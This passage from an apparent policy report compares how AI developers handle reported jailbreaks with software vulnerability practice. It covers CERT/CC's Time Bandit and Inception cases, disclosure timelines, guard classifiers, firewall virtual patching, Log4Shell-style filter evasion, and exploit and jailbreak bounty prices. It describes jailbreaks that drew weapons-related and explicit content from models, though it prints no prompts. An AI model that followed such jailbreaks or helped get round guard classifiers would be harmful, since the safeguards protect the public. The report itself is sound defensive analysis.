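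The mitigation may also have been partial. DevX reported that the jailbreak still worked in some cases while OpenAI was addressing it. In CERT/CC's own tests, ChatGPT had removed the offending prompt from the screen and said that it broke the rules, but then answered it anyway. A developer might fix that kind of fault without retraining the model, by making the safeguard that detects the attack also block the answer.

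*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes CERT/CC's second case, Inception, which Kuszmar also reported. The jailbreak worked on eight services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC told Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the report on 25 April, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days' notice.

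CERT/CC's note on the Inception jailbreak says that various vendors altered their services to prevent it, but gives no dates. The only company statement in the note is from DeepSeek, which replied after 21 days that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected", although the same note lists it among the affected services. CERT/CC's form was designed for software, where a product either contains a flaw or doesn't.

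In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude. He says he told Anthropic about Inception and one other jailbreak, and that the company marked both "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic has not answered his messages. The company does not appear to have replied publicly.

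Anthropic received CERT/CC's notice of the Inception jailbreak in March 2025. If the complaint is right, the jailbreak was usable about 20 months after the company first heard of it. Counting from July, the date the story gives for the jailbreaks, makes it only four months. July is when Kuszmar described his findings, which he had worked on with CERT/CC staff, in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (Kuszmar, 2026).

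The jailbreak may not have worked for all of that time. Anthropic could have blocked it on the models of early 2025 and lost the protection when it replaced them. Or Anthropic may have decided that the jailbreak was too minor to block everywhere. CERT/CC rated Inception as low severity on its own, and much of what Kuszmar obtained from the models, such as recipes for petrol bombs, is available elsewhere. His results also included advice on enriching uranium for weapons, which is harder to dismiss as minor. Only Kuszmar has reported the November test, but Anthropic could easily check his account because he says he used the original prompts.

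*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a public disclosure by a researcher called Malinor, describes a flaw that could lead Claude to produce prohibited content without being asked. Malinor reported it on 17 February 2026 and says that 94 days passed without a substantive answer, despite attempts through six channels at Anthropic and eight public bodies. clawdbytes (2026) adds that only two replies came from a person, both on 27 February. One thanked the researcher for "feedback and thoughtful suggestions", and the other passed the report to a security team. On day 58, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, reportedly with the flaw still present. Nobody else appears to have confirmed the flaw, so the case is better evidence of slow communication than of a slow fix.

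Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) gives a fuller timeline than most reports, but has no entry for a fix. On 1 January 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised images. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later.

The table adds two cases from earlier sections, the chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI and Amazon's report on Fable 5.

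| Case | Developer told | Next public date | Time between | What is known about a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit, OpenAI | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 days | Announced by the second date |
| Inception, Anthropic and others | 6 March 2025 for most | 25 April 2025 | 50 days | Undated changes; reportedly still worked on Claude in November 2026 |
| Chemical-weapon jailbreak, SpaceXAI | October 2025 | 3 August 2026 | About ten months | Only an automated reply |
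| Explicit images, OpenAI | 28 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 22 days | No date given |
| Context inheritance, Anthropic | 17 February 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 94 days | None reported |
| Amazon's technique, Fable 5 | About 11 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | About 20 days | New classifier in place at relaunch |

Among the AI cases, only Time Bandit and Fable 5 have both a dated report and an announced fix. The time from report to fix is an upper limit for Time Bandit and includes the 19-day suspension for Fable 5, so an average of the two would be meaningless. For software, by contrast, Schoen had data on 351 fixes.

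The six cases are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to go public when a developer ignores them, while a jailbreak reported through a bounty programme and fixed within a week may never be made public. Developers may therefore fix jailbreaks faster than the table suggests. They could show this by publishing how many reports they received and how long the fixes took, without revealing any attack.

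### What carries over to AI models

Software's exposure windows include the time users take to install a patch. Hosted models have no such delay, because when OpenAI or Anthropic changes a filter, the change applies to every later request. Their exposure windows should therefore be compared with the time software vendors take to produce a patch, such as the 52-day average in Project Zero's records. Time Bandit's 45 days is unremarkable by that standard.

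Six weeks is slow compared with the time needed to update a guard. Anthropic's response plan allows one to ten days for adjusting a classifier, and Sangfor retrains its guard in about 16 hours. If those figures are typical, a developer that takes six weeks probably spends most of that time receiving the report, judging it and deciding whether to act. In that case, better reporting channels could save more time than faster training.

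Models that people download are closer to ordinary software. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and someone who wants to misuse the old version has good reason to keep it.

Attackers also learn less from a fix to a hosted model. A software patch shows where the flaw was, and Mandiant's five-day average reflects how quickly attackers now use that information. With a hosted model, an attacker sees only that a prompt has stopped working, so the developer can release a filter as soon as it is ready without revealing a flaw that other users have yet to patch. The main exception is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Publishing the Inception jailbreak as soon as the first company had a fix would have exposed the other seven services.

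Deadlines would probably make AI developers faster, as they did software vendors, but publishing a jailbreak at the deadline does more harm than publishing a software flaw, because anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt, while turning a description of a software flaw into a working attack usually takes skill. Project Zero applies some pressure without that risk by announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline expires, with no technical details. It has done this since July 2025, under the policy in *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* (Willis, 2025). A similar notice for a jailbreak could give the model, the date of the report and the kind of harm, and the researcher could keep the prompt secret until every affected developer had responded.

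The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to checking the fix. An engineer who patches a program can run the original attack again, read the changed lines and often explain why the flaw is gone. These checks sometimes fail, as Li and Paxson's 7% figure shows, but they usually give a definite answer. With a jailbreak, the developer can only test a sample of variants and estimate how often they still succeed.

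A developer needs a large sample to rule out even a modest success rate. If 300 randomly chosen variants all fail after a fix, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 tries. If it were 1%, an attacker who tried 100 variants would have a 63% chance of finding one that works. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the developer would need to see about 3,000 variants fail in a row. These calculations assume that the attacker draws variants from the same pool as the tester, and an attacker who adapts to the new guard will do better.

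A new model version can also undo a jailbreak fix, so the developer has to repeat the sampling for each release. Rerunning the reported prompt costs almost nothing, and that test alone would have caught Inception if it did work again on Claude with the original wording.

"Resolved" is too vague a label for a jailbreak. A useful record would give the date of the fix, the models it covers, the number of variants tested and the share that still worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, notify every affected developer and publish the time to fix for each model. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but developers can choose not to take part.

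## What do web firewalls teach about temporary fixes?

A virtual patch is a rule placed in front of a program to block attacks on a flaw without repairing it. It is the closest thing in ordinary software to an inference-time mitigation. Website operators have used virtual patches for more than twenty years and have learned to write rules that keep working when attackers change their methods. They have also seen urgent changes knock websites offline and temporary rules stay in place for years.

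### How a virtual patch works

A web application firewall sits between a website and its visitors. It checks each request against a list of rules and blocks matching requests before they reach the site's own program. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit web security group, gives several reasons for using one. The site's developers may be busy, another company may own the flawed program, or a repair may require a new contract with an outside firm. The guide adds that a virtual patch works only on traffic that passes through the firewall and on attacks that match the rule, so the real repair should go ahead at the same time.

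OWASP's example is a flaw in a shopping add-on for WordPress, software for building websites. One field in the add-on's requests should contain a whole number, but the add-on doesn't check this, so an attacker can put database commands there. A block-list rule stops any request with a quotation mark in that field, because the known attack contains one. This rule is quick to write, but an attacker may find a version of the attack without one. An allow-list rule accepts only digits in that field. Since nobody can write a database command in digits alone, it also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet.

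An allow-list rule takes longer to write because someone has to find out what ordinary requests look like. OWASP considers such rules impractical for every field on a large site but feasible for a single field with a known flaw. It also warns against blocking only the exact text of a reported attack, since that protection soon loses its value.

The full procedure has six steps. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for a guard classifier.

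| Step | What the website's staff do | Equivalent for a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Install the firewall and agree who can approve an urgent rule | Build the guard and its retraining process before an attack |
| Identification | Learn of the flaw from a vendor, a test, the news or an attack | Receive a report of a jailbreak or detect one in use |
| Analysis | Find out what the flaw affects and whether a rule can stop attacks on it | Reproduce the jailbreak and check whether the guard receives enough information to catch it |
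| Creation | Write a rule that misses few attacks and blocks few ordinary requests | Generate variants, add harmless examples and retrain |
| Testing | Run the rule without blocking anything, then repeat the attack | Run the new guard silently on live traffic, then attack it again |
| Follow-up | Review what the rule blocks and remove it after the repair | Check whether the main model still needs the guard's help |

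In the testing step, the firewall records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Staff can then count the false positives before it blocks any legitimate visitors, though the flaw stays open in the meantime.

### Filters that describe the flaw

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next) did widespread damage through flaws that vendors had already patched. As Wang, Guo and colleagues explain in *Shield* (2004), many administrators had not installed the patches because patching might interrupt service or break something else, and the patches were hard to remove. Some firewalls searched for the text of known attacks, but a worm's author could vary the text.

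The Microsoft Research team instead wrote filters, called shields, that described the flaw. The Slammer worm, for example, spread through a Microsoft database program that set aside a fixed amount of memory for a certain type of message and didn't check that the message would fit. The shield for this flaw blocks any message of that type that is too long. Attackers can't evade it by changing other parts of the message, because only a message that is too long can exploit the flaw. Anyone who understands the flaw can write the shield before the first attack, whereas rapid response needs at least one working jailbreak to start from.

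Shields were also easy to test, because staff could replay old network traffic through a shield and see whether it blocked anything it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues ran 36 test cases on the Slammer shield, using various forms of request, and found no false positives. The database program used only 12 types of message, so a test could cover nearly everything an honest user might send.

The team then reviewed all 49 security bulletins that Microsoft published in 2003. Twelve described flaws in server programs that a worm might have used, and all 12 were easy to shield. Another 24 described flaws that an attacker could exploit only if the victim did something, such as visit a malicious web page, and most of these were hard to shield. Microsoft later revised the patches for ten of the 49 bulletins, eight of them because of harmful side effects. Those eight are 16% of the bulletins, about three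 times the share of harmful fixes that Li and Paxson found in open-source projects. The team argues that shields would probably have avoided these side effects because they do not change the program.

A later system, *ShieldGen* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2007), automated part of the work. It started from a single attack and used the data format to generate variants. A detector checked whether each variant still exploited the flaw, and the system used the results to search for a filter that covered the whole flaw. Peng and colleagues' rapid response also generates many examples from one, but a jailbreak has no data format to show which variants are possible.

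### How much a quick workaround can cover

Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2016), in *Talos*, measured how often a quick workaround exists and what its drawbacks are. Across five open-source programs, users waited an average of 52 days for a patch after a flaw became known. Developers fixed 43% of the flaws within a week, but a third took more than 30 days, and workarounds matter most for these.

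Unlike retraining a guard, writing a patch can take longer than testing it. For the eight flaws that took more than a day to patch, developers spent 89% of the time writing the patch. For one of these flaws, the last attempt came 96 days after the first. A patch has to remove the flaw while keeping everything else the program does. A workaround is quicker because it gives up some of the program's functions.

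The usual workaround is to switch off the feature that contains the flaw. Huang and colleagues found a suitable setting for only 25.2% of the flaws they examined in six programs. The share ranged from 6.7% for one program to 54.8% for Internet Explorer. A setting can also disable more than the flawed feature. Users of the web server lighttpd, for example, had to turn off every login method to avoid a flaw in one of them.

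The team's tool, Talos, adds a switch to individual functions, the units of code that make up a program. When the switch is on, the function reports an error instead of running, and the program handles this like any other error. Developers need to know only which function contains the flaw.

Talos stopped attacks on all 11 real flaws in the test, though in three cases the program lost something important. It could add a switch to 75.1% of functions, and 71.3% of the 320 switches that the team tried left the program's main features working. Multiplying these rates suggests that Talos could block attacks on 53.5% of flaws while keeping the main features working, about twice the share that ordinary settings cover. The estimate assumes that flaws are spread evenly across functions, which may not be true.

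The loss depended mainly on where the flaw was. Disabling code in a rarely used feature did little harm, but disabling code in a central one made the program useless, however precise the switch. The same distinction applies to Fable 5. Most people could do without its biology answers, but programmers could not easily do without its help with debugging.

### Log4Shell and the attackers' response

In December 2021, attackers learned that they could take over a server by getting it to record specially written text. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, was in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, released three firewall rules against the flaw, listed in its *CVE-2021-44228*.

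*Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, by Graham-Cumming and Martinho, describes the attacks Cloudflare saw. Someone revealed the flaw on Twitter at 14:25 UTC on 9 December, and the first attack after that came nine minutes later. Cloudflare also found three attempts from 1 December, so a few people had known about the flaw for at least eight days before it became public.

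For the first couple of days, nearly all attacks began with the same few recognisable strings, and simple rules caught them. Then attackers began to disguise the text. Some used standard encodings, which a good firewall can undo before it applies its rules. Others used a feature of Log4j that assembles words from smaller pieces, so the strings in the rules never appeared in the request. To read such a request correctly, a firewall would have to process it as Log4j does.

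Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 of these requests per minute on 10 December and 27,439 per minute two days later. The counts show how hard attackers were trying, but exclude the requests that got through.

Graham-Cumming and Martinho concluded that firewalls should treat any text that opens a Log4j command as suspicious, whatever follows it. Such a rule is harder to evade because every disguise still had to start with that opening. According to Gabor and Bluehs, Cloudflare later offered customers a fourth rule that gave wider protection but produced more false positives.

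The first official patch, Log4j version 2.15, was also incomplete, and version 2.16 followed, according to Fastly's *Log4Shell attacks (CVE-2021-44228) insights*. Fastly sells its own firewall but still recommended patching over any other response. Text can reach a log from inside a company's network without passing through a web firewall.

### The Cloudflare outage of December 2025

Four years later, a change meant to protect websites took many of them offline. A critical flaw in React, software that many sites use to build their pages, had become public. Cloudflare's firewall inspected at most 128 kilobytes of a request, while sites built with Next.js, a popular React tool, accept up to one megabyte by default. Cloudflare decided to inspect the full megabyte to protect as many customers as possible.

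According to Cloudflare (2025), staff were raising the limit gradually on 5 December when they noticed that an internal rule-testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so staff turned it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. On older servers, this triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. From 08:47 UTC, the affected websites returned error messages instead of pages. Staff reversed the change, and by 09:12 everything worked again. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

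The outage therefore came from a minor supporting change that skipped the gradual release staff were using for the main change. Cloudflare had a longer outage on 18 November for similar reasons. It had already planned to release such changes in stages but had not finished the work.

The larger limit also failed. According to Cloudflare, it caused a surge in false positives from existing rules, so the company went back to 128 kilobytes. Those rules may have matched more harmless text because they had more text to search. An AI developer could have the same problem if it extends a guard to longer prompts without remeasuring its false-positive rate.

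### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, news leaked of two critical PHP flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects dated statements from companies that tracked the attacks, including Amazon. The table combines these statements with press reports.

| Date | Event |
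|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks, and the PHP team announces patches for the next day |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees the first of several demonstrations of the attack |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP team releases the patches |
| 23 October | A related flaw becomes public without a patch |
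| 24–25 October | Researchers find evidence of successful attacks |
| 19 November | The PHP team patches seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete October fix |

For about a day, website operators knew about the flaws but could not repair them. Some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. This was the equivalent of withdrawing a model. Others turned off a feature that tracks file uploads. This made attacks harder, but a PHP developer whom Tsai quotes said that the "only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

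Operators could also rely on a firewall. Cloudflare (2026) had rules in place before the flaws became public. The rules checked responses as well as requests, so they could stop stolen data from leaving. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks both prompts and responses for a similar reason.

On 27 October, Cloudflare invited researchers to get past the rules. Someone succeeded within two days, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), an account by a web developer who helped to secure more than 300 sites. The rules could still be useful, because a public contest attracts people with the skill and patience to study one target, while most attackers look for easier targets. The same is true of Anthropic's classifiers, which four participants beat in a public test.

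It is hard to tell whether closing websites was worthwhile. Tsai quotes a report that one campaign took over 25 servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale attacks. The precautions may have helped, but the flaws were also difficult to exploit on a busy server, where other visitors' requests keep rearranging the memory an attacker needs to control. A site that closed on 20 October had also been open to attack for at least three days, since someone had the technique by the 17th.

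Some of the urgency around PHP's security fixes was avoidable. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that slow decisions and a shortage of specialists had delayed work on one of the flaws for months. A firewall company that learns of a flaw early can use such a delay to protect its customers quietly. WordPress gave Cloudflare early notice of two flaws in 2026, as Molteni, Choi and colleagues explain in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*.

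The PHP team was slower to address the related flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that it became public two days after the October patches, and that the team expected to fix it in the November release, nearly four weeks later. In *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, Arghire (2026) adds that the November release also completed the October fix. Operators who removed their firewall rules as soon as they installed the first patch therefore did so too early.

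### Do rules aimed at the flaw last longer for guards too?

The software evidence strongly favours rules that describe the flaw. The first Log4Shell rules worked well for only a couple of days, while the Slammer shield would stop any version of the attack. Such rules can even cover flaws nobody has found yet. When React's developers announced a new group of flaws in 2026, Cloudflare found that rules it had written for two earlier ones already gave some protection.

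The evidence on guards supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. A retrained guard handles unseen variants better than pattern rules do, but it still lets some through. A shield for Slammer would have blocked every variant, because every attack needed an overlong message to work.

A jailbreak also depends on getting a harmful answer, so filters that judge the answer are closer to shields than filters that look for a technique are. But attackers can have the model disguise its answer, much as Log4j attackers disguised their text, and a filter can't measure harm the way a firewall measures the length of a message.

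### Can an emergency guard break the service?

A guard can crash, as Cloudflare's firewall did, or block useful work, as Fable 5's July classifier did. Developers usually report only the second kind of failure, as a false-positive rate, but crashes can do as much harm. A crash that stops 28% of traffic for 25 minutes loses as many requests as a guard that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its second generation, would block in almost ten days.

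Releasing a change in stages limits the damage if the change is faulty. If Cloudflare had turned off its testing tool on 1% of its servers first, the same 25-minute outage would have affected about 0.28% of traffic. Staging a fix may leave a jailbreak open for an extra hour or two, but for most jailbreaks that is probably worth it, since the developer has often already taken days or weeks to get the fix ready.

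A developer must also decide what happens when a guard stops working. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to let traffic through unchecked in many such cases, because a website without its firewall is usually better than no website. This would be risky for a model that can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Unlike website operators, AI developers can instead send every request to a weaker model until the guard works again.

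### Why temporary rules stay

OWASP tells website staff to review their virtual patches periodically and remove those that the repaired program no longer needs. It acknowledges that many people keep them anyway because the firewall records attacks better than the program does. Some have to keep them because nobody can fix the program's source code. LevelBlue's *OWASP Virtual Patching Survey Results*, which covers 44 organisations, describes live web applications in this position. The survey is small and its participants volunteered, so it can't show how common this is.

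In the PHP emergency, about 100 of the 300 websites in Deniz's account needed changes to their own code before they could run a patched version of PHP, and some had gone untouched for years. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also notes that many servers run outdated versions. A firewall rule may be the only protection such sites ever get.

AI developers have even more reason than a website's staff to keep old protections, because they can't confirm that retraining has removed a jailbreak the way the staff can confirm that a patch works. If the retrained model later loses its resistance to the jailbreak, the old protection can still block the attack.

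The harm from keeping every fix is easy to overlook because each one adds little. Suppose every emergency update wrongly blocks another 0.02% of harmless requests, with no overlap between updates. After 25 updates, the guard would block an extra 0.5%, ten times the rate Anthropic reported for its second generation. Old fixes can also become harmful in themselves. Guo and colleagues found that some old fixes made a retrained model less capable.

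Removing an old fix is harder with a classifier than with a firewall. Staff can delete a numbered firewall rule without touching the others. A retrained classifier blends what it has learned from all its examples, so the developer has to take out the relevant ones, train it again and retest everything. Recording which examples came from which emergency makes this easier. The developer could then use live traffic to compare classifiers trained with and without an emergency's examples, and see whether the main model refuses the requests that only the older classifier would have blocked.

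Developers sometimes loosen a safeguard that customers notice constantly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. A small filter that annoys few people is more likely to stay because nobody asks developers to remove it.

### Where the comparison fails

The best firewall rules depend on knowing what a valid request looks like. A number field should contain only digits, and a message to a database has a maximum length. Prompts have no such format. A user can write a poem, misspell every word or switch languages halfway through, and the request is still valid. No allow-list rule can describe everything an honest user of a general chatbot might type, so guards have to learn from examples and will misjudge some borderline prompts. A developer can recover some of the advantage in a narrow product by restricting what users can enter. If a bank's assistant only lets customers choose from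 20 fixed questions, an attacker has almost no way to enter a jailbreak, but the assistant is also much less useful.

Wang and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Scripts in web pages were hard for their shields to filter, because scripts are so flexible that a filter would probably have to simulate running each one to find out what it did. A prompt is more like a script than a database message, since its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Guards that check the model's answer or its internal activations avoid some of the guesswork, because the model has already processed the prompt, but they still have to determine whether the result is harmful.

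Honest and harmful requests also overlap more for AI models than for web applications. Hardly any customer of an online shop needs to put database commands in a number field, so a rule that blocks them can come close to OWASP's goal of blocking no legitimate traffic. Attackers and defenders may ask a model for the same thing, so even a filter that interpreted every request perfectly would have to block some defenders or let some attackers through, unless it could identify who was asking.

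In other ways, a guard has the advantage. Every request to a hosted model can go through the developer's guard, whereas some traffic never passes through a website's firewall. Attackers also can't see a hosted guard, whereas shields ran on users' own computers, where an attacker could read them and learn where the flaw was.

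## What do prices for exploits and jailbreaks reveal?

A software exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its makers meant to prevent. Exploits have an established market, with published price lists and a few sales described in court papers, while jailbreaks have bounties and a small criminal trade. The price of either depends not just on how hard the attack is to find but also on who is buying, what else they could use, and how soon they expect a fix, so a developer can't judge its safeguards by the price of a jailbreak alone.

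### Who buys exploits

The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. Vendors pay researchers to report such flaws through bug bounty programmes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. Apple (2025) reports paying over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each.

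Governments buy exploits for spying and other operations, from contractors or through brokers. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, resells exploits to institutional clients. Criminals may get exploits from the same sources. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero in February 2026, it also sanctioned a suspected member of the Trickbot crime gang for helping the broker's owner.

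A vendor needs only enough evidence to repair the flaw, and the repair makes the exploit worthless. A broker's client wants an exploit that works reliably and that nobody else knows about. Pesoli and colleagues write the price of an outcome as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and other conditions of use, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. The cost of finding the flaw limits how many exploits reach the market, but does not set the price on its own. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, likewise argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, only an expected payoff for a particular buyer.

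Some buyers pay far more than others for similar exploits. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* compares Crowdfense's prices with prizes at hacking contests run by the Zero Day Initiative, which Trend Micro owns. Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much for an exploit chain (several exploits combined) that takes over a phone. The gap is smaller for researchers who can claim a reward from Apple. Apple's top award is $2 million before bonuses, and Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a similar attack on an iPhone, or 2.5 to 3.5 times as much. Bonuses can raise Apple's payment above $5 million, and a researcher who reports to Apple doesn't risk arming a hostile government.

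### Advertised prices and actual sales

Advertised prices for phone exploits have risen steeply since 2015. The table draws on Trend Micro, Paganini (2019), SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools*. A zero-click exploit works without the victim doing anything.

| Broker | Date of offer | Advertised price | Target |
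|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2015 | Up to $1 million | iPhone |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | Up to $2.5 million | Android, zero-click |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | Up to $2 million | iPhone, zero-click |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | Up to $3 million | Android or iPhone |
| Operation Zero | September 2023 | Up to $20 million | Android or iPhone |
| Crowdfense | 2024, still listed in April 2026 | $5–7 million | iPhone, zero-click |
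| Crowdfense | 2024, still listed in April 2026 | $5 million | Android, zero-click |
| Advanced Security Solutions | 2025 | Up to $20 million | Any smartphone |

These price lists are advertisements, and a broker can attract sellers with a maximum it rarely or never pays. Only an exploit that meets every condition earns the full amount. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) warns that public discussion mixes up four kinds of price, and cites brokers who put their commission at about 15–17%. The wording of an offer can also mislead. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero had raised its payments from $200,000 to $20 million, a hundredfold increase, but a US prosecutor described the same announcement as an increase for exploits priced between those two figures, which could mean a much smaller rise.

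Better evidence comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, a contractor that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports from court papers that his contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and that he received more than $1.3 million upfront. One contract, for $2 million, matched a price Operation Zero had advertised, so at least some of its listed prices were real. The contracts averaged about $500,000 per component, far below the $20 million headline price.

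Those prices are weak evidence of what the exploits cost to develop, because Williams had stolen them and could profit at almost any price. He estimated that losing two of the tools cost Trenchant about $35 million, many times what he was promised for all eight. The estimate may be too high, but secret tools can easily be worth more to an owner with government customers than to a thief who must sell them quickly. Williams received an 87-month prison sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Anyone considering a similar sale would have to weigh the risk of prison against the broker's offer.

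### Instalments and expected lifetime

Under Williams's contracts, the buyer generally owed him one payment after confirming that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. A vendor's update can disable an exploit, but the seller can sometimes adapt the exploit to work again.

In June 2025, Williams signed a contract for $500,000, with $300,000 to be paid at once and two further payments of $100,000, the last due in September. Suppose both later payments depended on the exploit still working, and that it had an 80% chance of surviving to the first date and, if it did, an 80% chance of surviving to the second. The expected payment is then

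$300,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.8² × $100,000 = $444,000.

If the vendor patched faster and each chance fell to 50%, the expected payment would be $375,000. The contract price would still be $500,000, so anyone tracking headline prices would miss the fall.

The calculation also works in reverse. A seller who would take $444,000 in cash instead of the instalments is acting as if each chance were 80%, if we ignore any dislike of risk. But buyers may also defer payment to discourage the seller from passing the exploit to a second customer, whose attacks might lead the vendor to discover the flaw. The deferred share is therefore only a rough guide to how soon the buyer expected a patch.

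Ellis compares exploits to "wasting options", financial contracts that lose value as their end date approaches. A jailbreak also loses value, but less predictably, because the developer can block it without announcing it. A criminal selling jailbroken access could offer a monthly subscription, which customers would cancel when the jailbreak stopped working.

### What developers pay for jailbreaks

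Public bounties for jailbreaks are much smaller than the top prices for phone exploits. Anthropic has raised its maximum bounty since 2024, and in July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

| Programme | Date | Reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | August 2024 | Up to $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | May 2025 | Up to $25,000 | Earlier participants and accepted applicants |
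| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks for biology | First half of 2026 | Up to $35,000 | Invited or accepted researchers |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded | Anyone |
| OpenAI, biology challenge for GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $25,000 for the first full success | Invited or accepted researchers |
| OpenAI, biology programme for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted researchers |
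| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | July 2026 | None | Anyone |

VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) gives the terms of the April challenge. Participants had to find one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions from a new chat in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding application, without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the challenge into a continuing private programme and said it could, at its discretion, give smaller awards for partial success. The announcement mentions no winner.

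The public programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March pays for failures such as prompt injection but not for jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private campaigns. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in mid-2025, it listed only Anthropic as offering a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical software flaw can earn a base reward of $100,000 from OpenAI, twice the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

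Whether a $50,000 reward is generous depends on the chance of winning it. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. A $25,000 reward for it would have come to about $7 per hour of participants' time, and a $50,000 reward to about $14. A skilled tester could expect to do better than the average participant, but would still risk weeks of unpaid work. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,000, the minimum that FAR.AI estimated for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a researcher needs a 28% chance of winning to break even on a $50,000 reward, or a 56% chance on a $25,000 reward.

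Actual payments can be far below the maximum. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it may also be that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is reading its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it has accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, so its payments don't show what a jailbreak is worth.

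### Who can claim a reward

The essay criticises both companies for limiting their jailbreak programmes to people with relevant experience who sign non-disclosure agreements. Capable amateurs have no obvious way to join. Accepted researchers can't publish their results to build a reputation, so the cash reward also has to make up for that loss.

The essay also objects to a rule in OpenAI's public programme that a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. An attacker who can keep trying can do plenty of harm with a less reliable injection. OpenAI accepts some less reliable attacks in other categories if the researcher shows that the effect is serious and not a fluke.

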